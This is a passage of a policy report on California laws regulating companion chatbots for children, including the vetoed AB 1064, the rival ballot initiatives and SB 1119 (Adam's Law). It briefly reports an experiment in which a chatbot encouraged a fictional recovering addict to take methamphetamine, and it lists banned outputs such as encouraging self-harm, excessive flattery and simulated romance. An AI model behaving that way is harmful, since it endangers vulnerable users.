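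The clause nonetheless responded to a real problem. Tosney describes an experiment in which researchers gave a chatbot the case of Pedro, a fictional man trying to quit methamphetamine. Pedro was tempted to take some to stay alert at work, and the chatbot encouraged him to do so. A narrower clause could have covered that reply by prohibiting validation that endangers a child, without mentioning factual accuracy.

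### What the lobbying records show

Common Sense Media blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". The available figures show heavy spending, but most cover many bills. The table combines state filings that Lima-Strong reviewed with company totals from Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026).

| Organisation | Lobbying in Sacramento | Period |
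|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $5 million | 2025 |
| Google | More than $3 million | 2025 |
| Chamber of Progress | Nearly $200,000 | January to June 2025 |
| TechNet | Nearly $200,000 | January to June 2025 |
| Common Sense Media | More than $94,000 | January to June 2025 |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association | $60,000 | January to June 2025 |
| American Innovators Network | $40,000 | January to June 2025 |
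| Tech Oversight California | $1,500 | January to June 2025 |

Google and Meta both listed AB 1064 among the bills they worked on, and their spending rose sharply in the second half of the year. Advertising is easier to connect to the bill. TechNet spent roughly $10,000 on digital advertisements that explicitly opposed it. The American Innovators Network spent more than $50,000 on over 90 advertisements about California politics. More than two dozen of them attacked AB 1064, warning that it would "hurt classrooms".

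In February 2026 Bauer-Kahan said that social media companies had spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session. The Daily Journal found her claim hard to verify but thought the overall spending totals lent it some support. She also said, incorrectly, that the bill never reached the governor's desk. Supporters also had influence. Jennifer Siebel Newsom, the governor's wife, spoke alongside Bauer-Kahan at an August 2025 event for children's online safety measures.

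Newsom's objection closely matched the industry's, but that does not show that lobbying changed his mind, because the "capable" test had a real problem. He promised to work with legislators on a new bill in 2026. The Assembly struck AB 1064 from its file on 22 January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). The campaign moved to ballot initiatives and new legislation.

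### Whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output

AB 1064 would probably have faced a constitutional challenge, though the veto message did not mention free speech. CCIA told Newsom that the bill was too vague and would violate minors' right to receive information. CCIA relied on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the 2011 Supreme Court decision that struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors.

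Such a challenge would have had to establish that a chatbot's output is speech. In the Setzer case, Judge Conway wrote in May 2025 that, at least at that stage, she was "not prepared to hold" that it was. But she accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, according to the law firm Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. Users' rights matter because a law can restrict what people may read even if the software that wrote it has no rights. Because the case settled, no appeals court will review Conway's ruling, and a federal trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

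Free-speech advocates criticised the ruling. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), calls Conway's analysis cursory. Barthold's *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that protecting it is better than letting the government decide which answers an AI may give. According to *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, most injury claims like the families' would probably fail unless the plaintiffs could prove incitement to violence.

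Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took the opposite view in an April 2025 analysis, arguing that the bill in effect prohibited unlicensed therapy and placed "content-neutral" limits on chatbots that were harmful by definition. They added that even if chatbot output is speech, courts routinely uphold such rules for adults, whose speech rights are stronger than children's. They cited *Ginsberg v. New York*, the 1968 case in which the Supreme Court allowed states to punish the sale of pornography to minors. That precedent would have helped defend the rule on sexual interactions. But the staff were defending a shorter list of behaviours, and the final bill's list is hard to call content-neutral because it depended on whether a chatbot encouraged drug use or agreed with a child's mistaken beliefs. The final bill's severability clause would have let a court strike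 down one item and keep the others.

California gained some support in August 2026, when a federal judge in San Jose refused to block SB 976, the state's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds. AB 1064 had copied its age rule from that law. Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026) reports that the judge held personalised feeds for minors to be a "mirror" of users' own interests and not protected speech. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacked the ruling for protecting a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. The judge's reasoning might extend to a chatbot's memory, which also tailors a service to its user. It gives less support to rules about what a chatbot may write, because a chatbot composes its own sentences while a feed arranges other people's posts.

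## The ballot initiatives and Adam's Law

After Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Common Sense Media proposed a ballot initiative with similar rules. California's voters can enact an initiative directly if its backers collect enough signatures to put it on a statewide ballot, and the governor cannot veto it. OpenAI proposed a rival initiative in December 2025. The two organisations merged their proposals in January 2026 but shelved the joint measure in February. Legislators then passed a new bill, SB 1119, called Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026.

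### Two rival initiatives

Common Sense Media filed the California Kids AI Safety Act about a week after the veto and reused much of AB 1064's wording, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. The measure also included ideas that legislators had cut from that bill. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's official review, *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025), it would have banned AI products that collect children's biometric data, and banned offering children companion chatbots capable of encouraging harmful behaviour. The state's Department of Justice would have sorted other products by risk and certified independent auditors. Schools would have had to stop pupils using internet-enabled devices during school time.

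The office expected that state costs could reach tens of millions of dollars a year, though fees and penalties might offset them. It also noted that some companies could respond by restricting use by people under 18, as Newsom had feared they would under AB 1064.

OpenAI's measure would have changed little for operators. Hiltachk's *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (2025), which a Sacramento lawyer filed on 5 December, repeats SB 243's duties and remedies almost word for word. Its general provisions mattered more, because they would have let legislators amend the law only by a two-thirds vote in each house and only in ways that furthered its purposes. If voters approved both measures, the one with more votes would have cancelled the other. A voter who wanted any protection might have supported both, and so helped the weaker one defeat the stronger. CalMatters (2026) reported that critics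 called OpenAI's move manipulative. The measure's stated purpose was to ensure that SB 243 took effect as intended.

### The merged measure

On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint proposal, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign and was still its only funder in April. Jim Steyer, Common Sense Media's chief executive, said combining their proposals would avoid confusing voters with competing measures, and called the joint measure the strongest of its kind in the country (Common Sense Media, 2026). He also told reporters he would prefer the Legislature to pass similar rules quickly, which would save the cost of a campaign, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

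The filed text, Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), covered most consumer conversational AI. Companies would have had to estimate users' ages, assess risks to children every year, offer parental controls and submit to annual independent audits. In return, Common Sense Media gave up its product bans, the school device rule and the right of families to sue over the new duties. The limits on romance were also weaker than its announcement suggested. Companies would have had to take reasonable measures against romantic role-play only if it was sexually explicit, involved telling a child to engage in sexual conduct or materially interfered with real relationships.

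The measure's filed text amends only the Business and Professions Code, an ordinary statute, and the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-036* (2026) calls it a "statutory initiative". CalMatters wrongly reported that it would amend the state constitution, and Padilla objected that this would make the rules unnecessarily hard to update. CalMatters also gave the number of signatures required as 874,641, which is the threshold for a constitutional amendment. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* gave the correct figure of 546,651. Padilla's concern was still partly justified, because the merged measure kept the two-thirds rule from OpenAI's original.

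### Why the sponsors shelved it

Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026), representing eight technology and children's groups, set out their objections in a letter to four committee chairs on 4 February. Their most persuasive objection was to the definition of "severe harm", which covered only significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. The required risk assessments would therefore have barely addressed the emotional dependence alleged in the Raine case. They also criticised the penalties, which were far lower than AB 1064's, and the lack of a private right to sue over the new duties.

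Some of the letter's other points were weaker. It said companies would have to alert a parent only when certain that a child would suffer severe harm, but the filed text set the threshold at a "material risk". The letter also warned that the measure appeared to block class actions under any law. The text did not bar class actions outright, but it expressly preserved only suits by individual children, which might have encouraged companies to argue that class actions were barred.

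John Bennett, director of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, also complained to the public broadcaster KQED that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI without the groups that had worked together on earlier bills. Common Sense Media did not directly answer the letter's points but repeated that the measure would be the country's strongest law on young people's use of AI, whether voters or legislators passed it.

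On 12 February the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2026) and the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead with the ballot measure. The encyclopedia article *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition* reports that the sponsors put the measure on hold after Common Sense Media met its opponents, and turned to negotiations with the Legislature. Opponents still wanted the measure withdrawn completely, and in March the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to do this, arguing that a company facing such lawsuits should not write the rules.

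### From initiative to statute

By 26 March Common Sense Media was supporting new legislation by Bauer-Kahan, Padilla and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (*Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids*, 2026). The three legislators had two bills on children's safety, SB 1119 and AB 2023. On 30 August Padilla had AB 2023 set aside (LegiScan, *CA AB2023*, 2026). The Assembly passed SB 1119 the next day, after two rounds of amendments that month, and the Senate gave final approval by 39 votes to 0 (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026).

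Much of the shelved initiative reappears in SB 1119's final text. Both documents use nearly the same words to address chatbots that discourage breaks, claim to be sentient or ask for gifts to maintain the relationship. Both also require companies to test their safety controls with "representative samples" of children and parents. The overlap shows that the initiative influenced the law, but not which clauses OpenAI proposed or what it sought in the later talks.

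The initiative's critics disagreed about the bill. Encode AI supported an earlier version, while the Children's Advocacy Institute, whose senior counsel had signed the February letter, opposed it, according to the Senate privacy committee's analysis. The final law addresses several of the letter's complaints. It covers severe psychological harm, lets families sue over its main protections and allows legislators to amend it by a simple majority.

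### Determining age or protecting everyone

Adam's Law uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so it probably covers ChatGPT too. But unlike SB 243, its protections don't depend on whether an operator knows that a user is a minor. Eichen and Leong explain that an operator must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children.

An operator that chooses to determine users' ages must first use the age signal under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which from 1 January 2027 requires certain app stores and operating system providers to send apps the user's age range. If the operator cannot determine a user's age that way, for instance because the user opens the chatbot in a web browser, it must instead follow the age rule in SB 976, the state's law on addictive social media feeds. The signal may show an adult's age range when a child borrows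 a parent's tablet.

The alternative avoids age checks but is unattractive for most businesses. Adults would have the same default time limits as children, and the operator could lift them only once it actually knew that a user was an adult. This option might suit a simple product that does not need memory or long sessions.

Operators may also exclude children altogether. They would still have to determine users' ages and publish how they do so, but would avoid most of the other duties. Minors could therefore still lose access, as Newsom feared. But the law reduces the pressure to exclude them because compliance depends on an operator's precautions, not on whether a chatbot is foreseeably capable of harm.

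### Duties to children

From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits children must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must cover foreseeable physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. The operator must explain how it tested for these harms and, if it used only publicly available benchmarks, justify that choice. It must then take measures that reasonably reduce the risks it found. A chatbot released before that date may not need an assessment until its next major update.

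The law also sets defaults for child users that only a parent can change:

- memory of earlier conversations is off
- push notifications are off
- a single session lasts no more than one hour
- chatting with all of the operator's companion chatbots totals no more than two hours a day.

The daily limit closes a loophole in SB 243's reminders, which a teenager may be able to reset by closing the app, but it does not stop a teenager from moving to another company's chatbot. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the text appears to allow memory by default if the operator has effective controls, such as keeping the chatbot from returning to risky topics. They may also reopen saved conversations, as long as the operator does not use those conversations to build a lasting profile.

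If an operator determines that a child poses a credible and imminent threat to their own life or safety, it must offer the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline, notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, or do both. It cannot notify the parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child. If the operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records, which could become evidence in a lawsuit, for at least three years.

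Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent a long list of outputs. Like AB 1064's list, it includes encouraging self-harm, disordered eating or drug use. It goes further on relationships, also covering chatbots that express or simulate romantic interest in a child, claim a special understanding of the child or encourage the child to rely on them for emotional support. These provisions restore an important part of the original AB 1064, since legislators removed emotional attachment from that bill before passing it.

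The sycophancy clause is also easier to defend than AB 1064's. It targets "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" and does not mention factual accuracy, so a chatbot can play along with a child's belief in Santa Claus. The phrase is still vague, since a tutor might reasonably be effusive with a discouraged pupil. But under a reasonable-measures standard, a few overenthusiastic replies alone would not put an operator in violation.

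### Audits from 2029

SB 1119 has two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors. The first version applies only if AB 1405 does not become law and take effect by 1 January 2027. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the bill became law on 9 September 2026. Under California's usual rule, it takes effect on 1 January, so the second version should apply.

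Under both versions, an operator must arrange an independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before it first releases a companion chatbot if that is later, and then every two years. The second version omits the first version's detailed rules on auditor independence and the requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury. AB 1405 covers independence instead, with a state registry of auditors and rules against conflicts of interest. But its ban on unregistered auditors starts on 1 January 2029, so an operator that completes its first audit in 2028 might be able to use an unregistered auditor.

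Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year are exempt from audits until 2032. This exemption probably covers many specialist companion apps, even though they are built for the kind of relationship that prompted the legislation. Audited operators must publish a high-level summary. The attorney general also receives a summary and can request the full report for cause, but must keep that report confidential.

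### Penalties and private suits

Adam's Law strengthens public enforcement but makes small private claims harder than they are under SB 243. The table compares the remedies in the two statutes, the vetoed bill and the initiatives.

| Measure | State penalties | Private suits |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | None | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| AB 1064 (vetoed) | $25,000 per violation | Damages for actual harm, including punitive damages |
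| Common Sense Media's initiative | $25,000 per violation | Three times actual damages or $5,000 per violation (capped at $1 million per child), whichever is greater |
| OpenAI's initiative | None | Same as SB 243 |
| Merged initiative | Up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct or false information | Same as SB 243 for its existing duties; none for the new duties |
| Adam's Law | Up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, or $15,000 if intentional | Actual damages for actual harm, with no minimum award |

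If an operator negligently failed to apply the one-hour limit to 10,000 children, and a court counted one violation per child, public prosecutors could seek up to $50 million, or up to $150 million if the failure was intentional. The penalties would go to public enforcement, not to the children.

Under Adam's Law, a family can sue only over certain duties, including crisis response, default settings and measures against harmful outputs. It cannot sue over a missing audit or the misuse of a child's data. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. A child who spent $500 on gifts that a chatbot solicited would have no claim for that loss. The law sets no minimum award, but this would make little difference to a family with large losses. Families can still bring product liability and negligence claims under other laws.

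### What survives of SB 243, and the six-month gap

Adam's Law repeals only SB 243's special rules for users an operator knows are minors. It keeps SB 243's duties towards all users, its yearly reports, and its private right of action, with the $1,000 minimum in damages. A child harmed because an operator failed to maintain a suicide protocol could therefore still sue under SB 243.

SB 1119 has no urgency clause, so the old rules for known minors end when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of their replacements don't begin until 1 July. Between those dates, neither statute will require operators to remind children every three hours that a chatbot is not human, or to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. The duty to determine age starts in January, before most of the protections that depend on it.

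SB 1119 has no transitional rule for those months. Padilla's SB 300 would amend the same section of SB 243 and could have preserved some protection against sexual content, but it was still in committee in July 2026, according to LegiScan. Operators can keep the old safeguards voluntarily, and other laws on sexual material and defective products still apply.

### Continuing objections and legal risks

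The American Innovators Network argued that an earlier version of SB 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups, while TechNet objected to its overlap with SB 243, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The audit exemption partly addresses the first objection. The law also lets an operator assess similar chatbots together and reuse comparable assessments made for other laws. But a small company that admits children must still build parental controls and assess its products. Repealing the rules for known minors removes some of the overlap, though operators must still meet two sets of requirements on suicide and self-harm.

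The time limits may be hardest on teenagers who use a general-purpose chatbot for schoolwork. If ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, two hours of help with an essay would reach the daily limit. A parent can raise the limit, but a 17-year-old without a linked parent account cannot, even if the accounts aren't linked because of a difficult relationship at home.

Adam's Law also involves a privacy trade-off. Operators may need more information about adults to establish their ages, and must monitor children's conversations closely enough to recognise a crisis. They cannot sell children's personal information or use it to target advertising, but they can show labelled advertisements based on a child's age or on interests expressed during the session.

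Meta, TikTok and Google have sued in federal court over another California law, a ban on addictive social media features for children that takes effect in January 2027 (Lecher, 2026, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*). Adam's Law could face similar free-speech objections, especially to its rules on what a chatbot may say. If a court struck down one of those rules, a severability clause would allow the rest of the law to stand. The law does not require operators to do anything that violates federal law, so Congress could override parts of it.
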